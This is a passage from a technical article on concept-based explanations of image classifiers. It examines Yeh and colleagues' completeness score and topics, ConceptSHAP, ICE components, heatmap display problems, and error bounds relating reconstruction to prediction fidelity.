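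A conference reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues called this example pathological, since part of a set of concepts usually gives part of the information. The objection is reasonable, particularly for the last convolutional layer, where the logits are weighted sums of the activations and no weighted sum can compute an XOR of features that combine additively. But the example proves that a set missing just one concept can explain nothing, which scoring each concept separately would not reveal.

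The score compares the recovered predictions with the true labels, not with the network's own output. Kůr and colleagues therefore distinguish it from what they call model completeness, which measures how well any function of the component scores can recover the original outputs. For example, if the network and the recovered predictions are each wrong on 10% of the images, but on different ones, they disagree on 20% of the images and η is still 1. Such an explanation would not help anyone find out why the network makes its mistakes.

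### What the extra network can contribute

A high score might also come from g. Yeh and colleagues gave g two layers with 500 hidden units. For ten topics at the end of ResNet-50, g would take 490 numbers and return 100,352. If its layers are fully connected, it needs about 50 million weights, roughly twice as many as ResNet-50.

Yeh and colleagues keep the original head after g, instead of training a new classifier on the scores, partly so that the measure takes account of the network they want to explain. But at the last convolutional layer, the head restricts g very little, because g can output activations that produce any list of logits as long as the classes' weight vectors are linearly independent. For example, if most squirrel photographs contained grass, g could learn to turn a high grass score into activations that the head classifies as "squirrel". The grass topic would then add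 to completeness even if the network ignored grass.

The function g can also use information that the network discards. Because of GAP, the head's output at this layer does not depend on whether grass is at the top or bottom of the image. But g receives the scores for each position, so it could use the layout of the scene to predict the class.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested how much a trained g can distort the measure. They used a ResNet-50 adapted to Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of about 100 kinds of objects. They gave a g of this type either random directions or the dense layer's class weights, which are all one needs, apart from the biases, to compute the logits. The recovered prediction matched the network's in 97.6% of cases with the random directions and in 9% with the class weights.

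A sound measure should have ranked the two sets in the opposite order. The exact numbers depend on how g is trained, since both sets fell to about 6% when Kumar and Ahuja trained g to match the logits instead of the class. They also used one vector per image instead of a grid of positions. Even so, the result undermines one use of the score that Yeh and colleagues suggest, which is that if completeness is very high but the topics make no sense to people, the network may rely on concepts that are hard to explain. A capable g would produce the same combination from arbitrary directions.

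### Training the topics

Completeness is a ratio of accuracies, and accuracy changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot maximise it directly. Yeh and colleagues instead maximise the average log probability that the head assigns to the correct class after the detour through the topic scores. This is the usual objective for training a classifier. They add two terms to make the topics easier for people to understand:

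maximize log p(correct class) + λ₁ · closeness − λ₂ · overlap

closeness = (1 / mK) · Σ (inner product of topic and position vector), summed over each topic's K nearest position vectors

overlap = (1 / m(m − 1)) · Σ (inner product of two topics), summed over all ordered pairs of different topics

The closeness term pulls each topic towards a group of patches that have similar representations in the network, and these patches later serve as the topic's example images. A topic that points between several groups would have patches with little in common. K is set to half the average class size, so that a topic needs many good examples but doesn't have to appear in every image.

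The overlap term discourages similar topics. The ear and grass topics of the toy image have an inner product of 0.2, and two identical topics would have one of 1. Because the term is an average over all pairs, it does little to prevent a few duplicates. With 70 topics there are 2,415 pairs, so one identical pair raises the average by only about 0.0004.

Gradient descent adjusts the topics and g together. A reviewer asked Yeh and colleagues whether g must be retrained after every change to the topics, since the best g depends on them. They replied that it doesn't, because once the joint training converges, g is at least locally the best for the final topics. Finding the topics and computing their importance for a collection of 27,000 animal photographs took about three hours on a single graphics card from 2017.

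The same reviewer counted five kinds of settings a user must choose: the architecture of g, the number of topics, the weights λ₁ and λ₂, the layer and the threshold β. The reviewer was especially unconvinced by the advice to start at the layer closest to the prediction and move to earlier layers until "the user is happy". In ICE, by comparison, the main choices are the layer and the number of components. Yeh and colleagues found that results were fairly stable when they varied some settings. On the animal photographs, completeness stayed above 0.9 for λ₁ and λ₂ between 2 and 20. They suggest making λ₁ and λ₂ as large as possible while completeness remains high, usually above 0.95.

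The threshold β was 0.2 for artificial images of shapes, 0.3 for film reviews and 0 for the animal photographs. At β = 0, the third step removes only negative products, so overlaps like the 0.2 in the toy image remain in the scores.

### In what sense this is a topic model

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in 2003. It assumes that each document has a mixture of topics, such as 70% sport and 30% finance, drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over mixtures. To generate each word, the model draws a topic from the document's mixture, then draws the word from that topic's word probabilities. Fitting LDA means working backwards from the words, ignoring their order, to topics and mixtures that could plausibly have produced them.

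To apply LDA to images, one needs something to count as a word. Several projects tried this with CNNs in 2017. Zhen, Birla and colleagues (2017), in *A Hybrid Supervised-unsupervised Method an Image Topic Visualization with Convolutional Neural Network*, ran photographs through AlexNet and treated every class label with a score above a threshold as a word in the image. From a week of pictures taken by a wearable camera, LDA produced topics such as driving, meeting colleagues and working at a laptop. They also tested it on 400 photographs of broccoli, frisbees, fridges and cows. AlexNet has no label for cows or frisbees, but it gives such photographs a typical combination of other labels, and LDA could group them by it. On average, 58% of the images in a category had the category's typical topic as their strongest topic, while only 19% had its typical AlexNet label as their strongest label.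 (The 84% that Zhen and colleagues emphasise counts an image's three strongest topics and is not comparable with the 19%.)

Billings (2017), in *Categorical Mixture Models on VGGNet activations*, came closer to the methods discussed here by using convolutional activations as words. An activation counted as a word in a photograph if it exceeded a threshold. The choice of threshold mattered a great deal, and at zero the topics were useless. With about 16,000 restaurant photographs and four topics, one topic consisted almost entirely of food pictures (5,095 of 5,147) and another mostly of pictures of the inside and outside of restaurants. A third topic was also about food, but Billings could not determine how the two food topics differed without looking at sample photographs, because activations have no names. When Billings used AlexNet-style class labels as words instead, one food topic was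 mostly desserts and another mostly soups.

A third project, *Self-supervised learning of visual features through embedding images into text topic spaces* (2017), used LDA to train a CNN rather than to interpret one. It ran LDA on the text of illustrated articles, then trained the CNN to predict each article's mixture of topics from its pictures.

Unlike these topic models, the method of Yeh and colleagues uses the correct labels of the images. It most closely resembles the supervised topic model, which McAuliffe and Blei proposed in 2008. A supervised topic model finds topics that both describe the documents and predict a label attached to each, such as the star rating of a review. Yeh and colleagues interpret their method in the same way, with each patch of an image having a hidden topic and the topics of all the patches together determining the class. In principle, the probability of a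 class is then an average over every possible assignment of topics to patches. They replace this average with a single calculation from the expected assignment, which they represent with the topic scores.

A reviewer of the paper by Yeh and colleagues objected that replacing the hidden topic assignments with their expected values is extremely poor unless the assignments are nearly certain. For example, if a hidden quantity is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the class is "squirrel" only when it is 2, then the probability of "squirrel" is 50%. But the expected value is 1, and at 1 the class is not "squirrel". The objection is correct, but it affects only the analogy with topic models. The algorithm never draws a hidden topic for a patch. It computes the scores by a fixed formula, and training and completeness depend only on those scores.

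The analogy with LDA is loose in other ways. In LDA, a topic is a list of probabilities, and a document's shares of the topics add up to one. In topic-based interpretation, a topic is a direction that may contain negative numbers, and the squares of a position's scores add up to one. The method uses no Dirichlet distribution, and it learns topics by gradient descent instead of the statistical procedures that normally fit topic models. Most importantly, LDA has to account for all the words in a document, while topic-based interpretation has no term for reproducing the activations. ICE is closer to LDA in that respect.

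### ConceptSHAP: dividing completeness among the topics

Completeness belongs to the whole set of topics. To find out how much each topic matters, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. They call the result ConceptSHAP. Imagine adding the topics one at a time, in some order, and noting how much completeness rises with each. A topic's ConceptSHAP value is its average gain over all possible orders:

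s(i) = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! · |S|! / m!] · [η(S with i) − η(S)], summed over all sets S of topics without i

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the topics in S come before topic i.

Suppose ear alone has a completeness of 0.7, grass alone 0.3, and both together 0.9. Ear adds 0.7 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.65. Grass adds 0.3 or 0.2, so its value is 0.25. In the XOR example, a feature adds 1 if it comes last and nothing otherwise. Each of the m features comes last in 1/m of the orders, so each has a value of 1/m.

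The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the values of all the topics add up to the completeness of the whole set, as 0.65 and 0.25 add up to 0.9.
- *Symmetry*: two topics that add the same amount to every set of other topics have the same value.
- *Dummy*: a topic that never adds anything has a value of zero.
- *Additivity*: if one combines two completeness scores in a weighted sum, the topics' values combine in the same way.

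These axioms make the division fair, but the values can still be hard to interpret. Suppose two topics both stand for grass and carry the same information, so that completeness is 0.8 with either topic or with both. Each topic then gets a value of 0.4, even though removing either one would not reduce completeness. A low value may therefore mean that a topic is unimportant or that it has a near-duplicate.

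Computing the Shapley values exactly for 53 topics would require evaluating about 9 × 10¹⁵ sets of topics, so Yeh and colleagues estimate them with KernelSHAP, which uses regression on a sample of the sets.

A per-class form of the completeness score shows which topics matter for one class, such as "rabbit". It takes the accuracy of the predictions recovered from the topic scores on the rabbit images alone, and subtracts the accuracy of guessing on those images. It then divides by the whole network's overall accuracy minus that of guessing, so that the average of the class scores, weighted by class size, equals the overall completeness. A class can therefore score above 1. If the network's overall accuracy is 90%, guessing is right 2% of the time, and the recovered predictions are right for 98% of the rabbits, the score for "rabbit" is (0.98 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 1.09. Squirrels wrongly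 classified as rabbits do not lower the "rabbit" score, because those images count towards "squirrel".

As Kůr and colleagues point out, ConceptSHAP divides a score for a whole dataset among concepts, while attributions like ICE's explain the output for an individual image. ICE contributions can also be negative, like the −0.25 for grass in the toy image. ConceptSHAP would give grass a positive value for helping to identify the class, whether its presence counted for or against the class. In a test on film reviews, topics of praise and topics of criticism all had positive values.

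### Fifty kinds of animals

The main experiment on photographs used Animals with Attributes, which has 50 animal classes. Yeh and colleagues trained their topics on 26,905 images and evaluated them on 2,965 others. The network, Inception-V3, classified 90% of the test images correctly. The researchers learned 70 topics and then deleted one of every pair with an inner product above 0.95. This removed 17 near-duplicates, which had formed despite the overlap term, and left 53 topics.

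Yeh and colleagues took the topics from Mixed_5d, a much earlier layer than the last convolutional one. Each position in Mixed_5d covers only 127 × 127 pixels, and they wanted patches small enough to show to people. At a slightly earlier layer, with patches of 95 × 95 pixels, they found smaller things, such as eyes instead of heads. The results therefore show what the method can do with this network, but they do not directly describe the features that reach its dense layer.

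Many topics mattered to several classes. One topic, whose nearest patches showed grass, was among the most important for squirrel, rabbit and bobcat. Another, shared by squirrels, rabbits and weasels, showed oval heads with large, round, black eyes. A third showed the more rectangular heads of bobcats, lions, leopards and tigers, but also of antelopes and gorillas. Other topics seemed to represent sky or sea, sandy ground, and a grey background resembling asphalt.

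The experiment shows that a grass score helps g and the head to recover the right label. The grass topic suggests that the network partly recognises a squirrel by its surroundings, but to show that the network itself relies on grass, one would have to change the grass in an image and see whether the prediction changes.

Yeh and colleagues compared their topics with directions from PCA, k-means and ACE. Their topics had the highest completeness, which is unsurprising because only their method trains for it. In a more informative comparison, they removed the prediction term from the objective and kept the closeness and overlap terms. Completeness was then much lower, so resemblance among patches was not enough to find directions that preserve the classification. In this setting, g also could not make up for every poor choice of directions, which is some evidence against the worry raised by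 Kumar and Ahuja's random directions.

It is less clear whether people can recognise the topics. The published examples include only the more coherent topics, those whose nearest patches had an average inner product above 0.8 with the topic. In a small study, ten people saw four patches from a topic and had to pick a fifth from three candidates. They were right 73% of the time for the learned topics, 60% for k-means and 27% for PCA, while guessing would give 33%. The study used only three topics per method, so each percentage comes from 30 answers. The learned topics beat k-means by four answers, which is too few to show that they are easier to recognise.

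### Shared topics and class-by-class components

ICE would analyze the same 50 classes separately. With ten components per class, it would produce 500 components, including separate grass components for squirrel and rabbit photographs. These two components might point in almost the same direction, but the method would not link them, so someone would have to notice the resemblance by comparing components or example images. With shared topics, one can check directly which classes depend on grass.

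Shared topics also make it easier to explain why the network chose one class over another. To explain why it classified an image as a squirrel rather than a rabbit, ICE would need to describe the image with both classes' components. Kumar and Ahuja point out that components learned only from images of one class reconstruct images of another class badly. The rabbit components would leave a large residual on a squirrel photograph, and their contributions could be far from the network's logit for "rabbit". Topics trained on all the classes avoid this problem.

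Fitting each class separately also has advantages. A user who cares about one class can run ICE on that class alone. Adding a class later leaves the existing ICE components unchanged, whereas topic-based interpretation requires retraining all the topics. ICE can also use all its components for the details of one class, such as the different parts of a zebra, while shared topics have to cover every class. If all 50 classes are equally common, a topic that helps only with images of one class can raise the overall accuracy by at most two percentage points, so learning it brings little benefit when the number of topics is limited. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, on which Yeh and colleagues did not test their method, the limit would be 0.1 percentage points.

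## How components are turned into maps over the image

ICE and topic-based interpretation both compute numbers for every position in the grid, so their results can be overlaid on the photograph as maps. The published maps look similar, but they come from three different mathematical objects.

### Coefficients, reconstructions and topic responses

ICE's coefficient maps have the shape h × w × k, or 490 numbers per image with ResNet-50 and ten components. The reconstruction has the original shape, h × w × d, or 100,352 numbers. Topic responses, the inner products of the position vectors with the topics, have the shape h × w × m, or 3,430 numbers with 70 topics.

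Only the reconstruction can go straight into the classifier, because GAP and the dense layer take d channels as input. The coefficient maps must first be multiplied by P, which is a fixed calculation, and the topic responses must first pass through g, the extra network that Yeh and colleagues train.

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2024), in *Deep Model Interpretation with Limited Data*, use the term "interpretation maps" for both ICE's reconstruction and the topic responses. They write that they pass these maps to the classifier, but they do not mention g. The topic responses cannot go directly into the classifier, because they have m channels and its dense layer takes d. Their estimate of the computation required includes a trainable module in addition to the topics, so they probably used g.

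The toy image from the earlier sections shows how the three objects differ. The topic responses in this table are plain products, without the scaling and threshold that Yeh and colleagues apply.

| Position | Coefficients (ear, grass) | Reconstruction | Topic responses (ear, grass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1, 0 | (2, 1, 0) | 2.24, 0.45 |
| Top right | 0, 1 | (0, 1, 2) | 0.45, 2.24 |
| Bottom left | 1, 1 | (2, 2, 2) | 2.68, 2.68 |
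| Bottom right | 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0 |

The ear topic responds most strongly at the bottom left because the two topics overlap, even though the bottom left contains no more ear than the top left. The scaled score is higher at the top left (1) than at the bottom left (0.71). Two maps of the same topic on the same image can therefore peak in different places.

### How ICE displays a component

Zhang and colleagues turn a coefficient map into a highlighted photograph. They rescale the map with

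scaled value = (coefficient − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

so that its values run from 0 to 1. They then match the map to the size of the photograph and highlight only the regions above 0.5. The cut-off is a convention, and a lower one would highlight a larger area. Zhou and colleagues, for example, kept everything above 20% of the maximum when they drew boxes around objects from class activation maps.

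One highlighted photograph is rarely enough to tell what a component stands for, so ICE also shows prototypes, which are the photographs with the highest mean coefficient for that component. Each prototype has the component's region highlighted. Zhang and colleagues showed five prototypes per component in their human study. They warn that prototypes taken from the training data could expose private images.

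Choosing photographs by their mean coefficient favours those in which the component covers a large area. If an ear fills 40 of the 49 positions with a coefficient of 1 at each, the mean is 0.82. If a distant animal's ear covers two positions with a coefficient of 5 at each, the mean is 0.20, although the component is much stronger there.

Yeh and colleagues show a topic's nearest patches instead of whole photographs, and if several come from one photograph, they show only the closest. Their scores don't depend on the strength of the activation, so a patch with very weak activation can rank first. ICE's prototypes show where a component is strong and widespread, while these patches show where the activation aligns most closely with the topic's direction, and a typical image may not resemble either.

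Rescaling causes a more serious problem when someone uses the display to explain a new image. If the minimum and maximum come from that image alone, the ear map (1, 0, 1, 0) and a map a tenth as strong, (0.1, 0, 0.1, 0), look identical after rescaling, even though they contribute 1.25 and 0.125 to the logit. Even a map with the values 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0.01 would get a fully highlighted spot, because its largest value always becomes 1. This problem mostly doesn't affect prototypes, since ICE selects them for their high coefficients.

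The remedy is to use one scale for all images. Collins and colleagues similarly set one cut-off per component when they converted their heatmaps into outlines. The cut-off was the 75th percentile of the component's values over all images, so an image with only weak values gets no highlighted region.

### Merging several maps into one heatmap

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas draw a single heatmap per image. They add up the values in each interpretation map, keep the few maps with the highest sums, and take the largest value among these at each position. Then they enlarge the result and lay it over the image.

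With topics, each map in this procedure belongs to one topic. With ICE, each interpretation map is one channel of the reconstruction, and several components may contribute to it. The three reconstructed channels of the toy image are (2, 0, 2, 0), (1, 1, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2, 0), in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. Each channel sums to 4. Keeping all three gives the heatmap (2, 2, 2, 0).

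This heatmap is equally bright for an ear, grass, or both together, because taking the maximum discards which component was active. Using the coefficient maps instead would not help, as their maximum is (1, 1, 1, 0). The procedure also does not use the class's weight vector, so a bright position may have raised the logit, lowered it or left it unchanged.

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas used the heatmaps to check by eye whether components learned from fewer images highlight the same regions. The heatmaps are adequate for this check, but they cannot explain a prediction.

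### Splitting a class activation map into components

A class activation map does use the weights, and ICE's components divide it up exactly. With s for the coefficients at a position and u for the residual there, the value of the map is

M(x, y) = s(x, y)Pw + u(x, y)w

Since Pw contains the component weights, the first term is a sum with one entry per component:

class activation map = Σ (component weight × coefficient map) + residual map

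In the toy image, ear has a weight of 2.5 and grass a weight of −0.5:

| Position | Ear: 2.5 × coefficient | Grass: −0.5 × coefficient | Class activation map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Top right | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bottom left | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1 |

The means of the two component maps are the contributions to the logit.

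In ICE's display, the grass component would highlight the top right and bottom left as brightly as the ear component highlights the left half. Someone who looked only at the maps might conclude that grass had raised the class score, when it lowered it. ICE's explanations list the weights, but the reader has to combine them with the maps. Multiplying each map by its component's weight, and using one colour for positive values and another for negative ones, would show the sign directly. It would also show the strength, provided that all components share one colour scale.

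The residual map is more informative than the residual term in the logit, because errors at different positions can cancel in the logit. In the earlier example with (2.4, 1.2, 2.4) at the bottom left, the residual map is −0.2 at that position and zero elsewhere. If another position had a residual of +0.2, the contributions would add up to the correct logit, but the component maps would still be wrong at both positions.

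Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) had already split class activation maps in a related way in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, but they decomposed the weight vector w, whereas ICE decomposes the activations. They used directions for 660 labelled objects and parts, each from a classifier trained to detect one concept at single positions of the grid. Step by step, they added the directions that best reproduced w, allowing only positive amounts because negated concepts are harder to understand. Each chosen direction gives a heatmap, and the heatmaps plus a residual add up to the class activation map.

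This gives every heatmap a name, but the labelled concepts may not cover what the network uses. For one picture classified as "topiary garden", "hedge" accounted for 21% of the score, and six other concepts, among them "palm", "tail" and "sheep", for 3% to 8% each. The remaining 46% was residual. For a picture of a living room, the residual was 40%. ICE's directions are not limited to labelled concepts, but they have no names.

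### How well the maps locate things

Even when the map is split correctly, its locations are imprecise. Enlarging a 7 × 7 map to 224 × 224 pixels turns 49 numbers into 50,176, and smooth interpolation makes the result look as if every pixel had been measured. Each grid cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, but the receptive field of a position is far larger.

In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) criticised the same practice in a family of networks that classify by comparing position vectors with stored examples. To explain a classification, these networks enlarge a similarity map and draw a box around its highest 5%. But in most of them, a position depends on 100% of the image on average, and the lowest figure was about 70%, for VGG19. They also point out that enlargement assumes the grid lines up with the photograph. If a layer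 swapped the grid's rows and columns, the enlarged map would highlight the wrong places.

These percentages refer to theoretical receptive fields, so they overstate the practical problem. Carmichael and colleagues propose mapping each position back to its full receptive field and using networks with smaller fields. For an existing ResNet-50, their mapping would mark almost the whole photograph for every position, which is correct but of little use.

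A more informative check is to change the pixels outside the highlighted region and see whether the map changes. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) builds this check into the training of networks like those that Carmichael and colleagues studied. The network processes each image twice, once whole and once with everything masked except the region where the map is in its top 10%. Training penalises any difference between the two maps. One could run the same comparison on ICE without retraining, by masking the photograph and recomputing the coefficients. A large change would suggest that the highlighted value depended on pixels elsewhere, though it could also occur because a mostly blank photograph is an unusual input.

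Networks can also recognise a concept from the wrong part of an image. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows heatmaps for concepts that people labelled in photographs of birds. The heatmap for "grey leg" covered the whole body of a nuthatch, and one for "blue crown" highlighted an area around the leg. A likely reason is that features of a species occur together, so a network can predict the colour of a bird's legs from its plumage.

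*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compared the peak of each concept's map with the position of the body part the concept refers to, using CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The peak fell within a set distance of the right part 42% of the time when the networks were trained on labels for whole species, and 48% of the time when they were trained on labels for individual photographs.

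These networks learned named concepts, so a misplaced map is easy to notice. In ICE, however, a person names each component after looking at its map. If a component responds to plumage but its map highlights legs, the person will probably call it "leg", and nothing in the display will show that the name is wrong.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids enlargement by building a different kind of network. Its B-cos layers have no bias and multiply their input by a matrix that depends on that input. For any one image, the stack of layers therefore reduces to a single matrix, from which one can compute each pixel's contribution to a concept. These contributions add up to the concept's activation, and the contributions of all the concepts add up to the logit. In one image of a school bus, the concept "yellow" accounts for 4.3% of the logit.

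This is exact, unlike an enlarged coefficient map, but it only works for networks built like this, so it cannot explain an existing ResNet-50. The contributions also hold only for the unchanged image. Changing a pixel also changes the matrix, so removing a pixel that contributes 5 does not necessarily lower the activation by 5.

### Finer maps from earlier blocks

Collins and colleagues found that their enlarged heatmaps were blobs that did not quite match the outlines of objects and parts, so they sharpened the heatmaps with an algorithm that also uses the photograph. For a set of elephant pictures, this raised the overlap with hand-drawn outlines from 65% to 76%. However, the sharper outlines came from the photographs, so they give no further information about the network.

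Earlier layers give more detail because their grids are finer. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the last three blocks of ResNet34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, have grids of 28 × 28, 14 × 14 and 7 × 7. *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) compares maps from the last block alone with maps from all three.

The starting observation is that a class's weight vector is a poor example of the class, because it separates the class from the others without describing what its images have in common. On three datasets, the average cosine similarity between the weight vector and the pooled vectors of the class's images was about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction. When a single k-means centre per class replaced the weight vector, the average was between 0.79 and 0.93.

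Boubekki and Clemmensen therefore describe images with k-means centres. Their method has four steps:

1. Enlarge the outputs of the chosen blocks to the same grid, scale them and join them into one long vector per position.
2. For each class, run k-means on these vectors from the training images to find five centres, or ten for the bird photographs.
3. In a new image, assign each position to the nearest centre of any class. This divides the image into segments, which form the explanation map.
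4. Predict the class whose centres have received the most positions.

Each position belongs to exactly one centre, so the map always shows which centre was active there. However, a position with both ear and grass can be assigned to only one centre.

A second map shows how important each segment is. It begins with the class activation map, divided by the squared length of the weight vector so that classes are comparable. The method enlarges this map to the next finer grid and replaces the values in each segment with their average, then repeats both steps for the preceding block. If a segment covers two positions with values of 3 and 1, both become 2. The final map therefore takes its outlines from the finer grids but its importance values from the 7 × 7 grid of the last block, so it can make importance look more precisely located than it is.

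The accuracy of the predictions in step 4 indicates how much class information the segments keep:

| Test images | ResNet34 | Last block | Last three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| STL10 (ten kinds of objects) | 86.1% | 85.5% | 77.9% |
| CUB-200 (200 species of birds) | 79.1% | 75.2% | 52.8% |

Boubekki and Clemmensen say that using three blocks slightly reduces performance. That is fair for the digits, but on the birds accuracy falls by 26 percentage points. They attribute the loss to a less distinct class signal in the earlier blocks. This makes sense, since many species share the same colours and textures, and telling them apart requires combinations of these that the network forms later.

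The study gives only examples as evidence that the finer maps are beneficial, such as a woodpecker divided into more detailed segments. It does not measure whether the segments match parts of the bird or help people understand the network. It also measures accuracy against the true labels, so the results do not show how often the segments lead to the same prediction as ResNet34, including when ResNet34 is wrong.

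## What can be proved about components and predictions

ICE fits its components to the activation maps, but its users want to understand the prediction. Kůr and colleagues prove that a good fit to the activation maps limits how wrong the recovered prediction can be. Their result relates three errors. Each is a root mean square, the square root of the average squared error over a set of images.

- *Reconstruction error* is the length of an image's residual U, taken over all positions and channels.
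- *Fidelity error* is the difference between the network's logit and the logit of the reconstruction.
- *Model completeness error* is the difference between the network's logit and the best estimate of it that any function could compute from the coefficient maps alone.

The result is

model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the head can amplify a change in its input. If the activation maps move by a distance of 1, the logit changes by at most L.

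ICE computes a logit from the coefficient maps by multiplying them by P, averaging, and applying w and b. The model completeness error allows this function, so the best allowed function is at least as accurate, which proves the left inequality. For the right inequality, the two logits of any single image differ by at most L times the length of its residual. This bound still holds after squaring both sides, averaging over the images and taking the square root.

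For ICE, L is the length of w divided by √n, where n is the number of positions. ResNet-50 has 49 positions, so its L is the length of w divided by 7. This follows because the logit error is the dot product of w with the mean residual, so it is at most the product of their lengths, and the mean residual is at most 1/√n times as long as the whole residual.

In the toy image, w has length 1.22 and there are four positions, so L is 0.61. The residual (0.4, −0.8, 0.4) from the earlier example has length 0.98, so the logit error is at most 0.60. The actual error is 0.05. A residual of this length would produce an error of 0.60 only if it pointed along w and were spread evenly over all four positions.

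### How loose the bound is

Kůr and colleagues checked the bound on ResNet-50 with 5, 25 and 50 components, fitted to ImageNet images of all classes together. At the last convolutional layer, the fidelity error of NMF was about a tenth of the bound, for the same two reasons as in the toy image. The residuals mostly pointed in directions to which the dense layer responds weakly, which accounts for a factor of about 0.26. Errors at different positions also partly cancelled, which accounts for a further factor of 0.39.

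The bound helps explain why NMF preserves predictions even though it ignores the classifier. An exact reconstruction gives the same logit as the original activations, and a smaller residual lowers the upper bound on the error. The bound has little use as an estimate, because anyone with access to the network can measure the fidelity error directly.

In a trained network, the reconstruction error limits how much the predictions can change. The weights are fixed, so L is finite, and the softmax cannot increase the distance between two lists of logits. *FACE* therefore overstates its case when it argues that a small reconstruction error offers no control over predictions because the dense layer's weights and the softmax could amplify it without limit. A smaller reconstruction error lowers the limit but does not guarantee a smaller change in predictions. In *FACE*'s test on ImageNet with ResNet-34,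 ICE had a smaller reconstruction error than FACE (0.30 against 0.50) but a larger KL divergence between original and recovered predictions (0.36 against 0.22).

*FACE* uses Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities add up to at most √(2 × KL divergence). For a divergence of 0.22, the limit is 0.66 (complete disagreement would give 2), so this guarantee is fairly loose too.

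The left inequality allows for a function that predicts the logits from the coefficients more accurately than ICE does. Kůr and colleagues looked for one by refitting the linear step and by adding a small neural network as a correction. For NMF at the last convolutional layer, the best function they found reduced the error by only 4%. A better one may exist, but the result suggests that ICE's simple sum loses little of the information about the logits that the coefficients contain.

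The coefficients may still not contain enough information about the prediction. In the same experiments, the typical error in the predicted class's logit was about 6, which is large, although at most 50 components were used for all 1,000 classes. ICE fits each class separately and may have a smaller error.

### Three ways to measure a contribution

Researchers commonly measure what a component contributes to a logit in one of three ways. For the ear component of the toy image, they give:

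- *Insertion*: start with no components, where the logit is the bias of 0.1, and add ear. The logit rises to 1.35, so ear contributes 1.25.
- *Occlusion*: start with both components, where the logit is 1.1, and remove ear. The logit falls to −0.15, so ear again contributes 1.25.
- *Gradient-times-input*: multiply the slope of the logit with respect to ear's mean coefficient, 2.5, by that mean, 0.5. The result is 1.25.

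They agree because the head is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) and ICE's decoder is linear. The logit of the reconstruction is the bias plus one term per component, where each term is the component's weight times its mean coefficient. Adding or removing a component changes only its own term, whatever other components are present, and the slope of each term is the component's weight. Kůr and colleagues prove this for any linear decoder followed by an affine head, including PCA and k-means at the last convolutional layer. The sum of the contributions and the bias therefore differs from the network's logit by exactly the fidelity error.

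The agreement requires that the other coefficients stay fixed. Removing ear and then refitting grass to the original position vectors would assign some of the activation in the shared channel to grass, raising its mean coefficient from 0.5 to 0.6. The logit would fall to −0.2, so ear would appear to contribute 1.3.

### When the head is not affine

The three measures can disagree if the explanation starts from an earlier layer, or if it concerns a probability instead of a logit. Suppose the logit is max(0, ear + grass − 1) and both coefficients are 1, so the logit is 1. Insertion gives each component a contribution of 0, because neither alone raises the logit. Occlusion gives each a contribution of 1, because removing either lowers the logit to 0, and gradient-times-input also gives each 1. The contributions add up to 0 for insertion and 2 for the other two measures, so none of the sums equals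 the logit.

The bound on the fidelity error still holds, because a ReLU never increases distances. For a head with several layers, multiplying the limits of the individual layers gives L, although this product may be far too high.

Kůr and colleagues also bound how far the contributions can be from adding up:

additivity error ≤ M × √(mean of the fourth power of the coefficients' length)

M limits how quickly the slopes of the head change. Such a limit exists for a softmax, whose slopes change smoothly, but not for a ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. A guarantee based on M therefore does not apply to the earlier layers of ResNet-50, where it would be most useful.

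Even where M can be estimated, the bound is too loose to be of much practical use. In a test with a nonlinear decoder, it was between about 1,700 and 2,700, while the sum of the contributions differed from the reconstructed logit by at most 4.5. (The decoder contained a ReLU, so strictly no finite M exists, and the test estimated M from sampled pairs of nearby points.) Gradient-times-input had the smallest error, at most 0.25.

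### When PCA would give the most complete components

If a small residual helps to preserve predictions, one might expect PCA, which leaves the smallest squared residual, to give the most complete components. Yeh and colleagues prove that it does under special conditions. They replace accuracy in the completeness score with a surrogate, the squared distance between the recovered output and the correct label, and assume that

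- the head preserves all distances between activations,
- the network gives the correct class of every image a probability of 1,
- each image has only one position vector,
- the scores are plain inner products, and the function that converts them back into activations is linear.

PCA's directions minimise the squared error in the activations. They also minimise the squared error in the outputs, because the head preserves distances. Since the outputs equal the correct labels, these directions also maximise the surrogate.

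Yeh and colleagues call these assumptions extremely stringent and say that they may not hold in general. For example, ResNet-50's dense layer reduces 2,048 numbers to 1,000, so some different activations produce the same logits and the layer cannot preserve all distances. The layer responds strongly to changes in some directions and not at all to changes in others, while PCA weights errors in all directions equally.

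Together, the assumptions are even more restrictive than they look. If all squirrel photographs produce the same output and the head preserves distances, they must all have the same activations. Each class would then be a single point, with no variation within it from which to find components such as ears or grass. If the classes were also equally common, these points would be spread equally in all directions, so PCA could not rank one direction above another.

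### Different components with the same reconstruction

All of these results take the components as given. But many sets of components can produce the same reconstruction. For any invertible k × k matrix Q,

SP = (SQ⁻¹)(QP)

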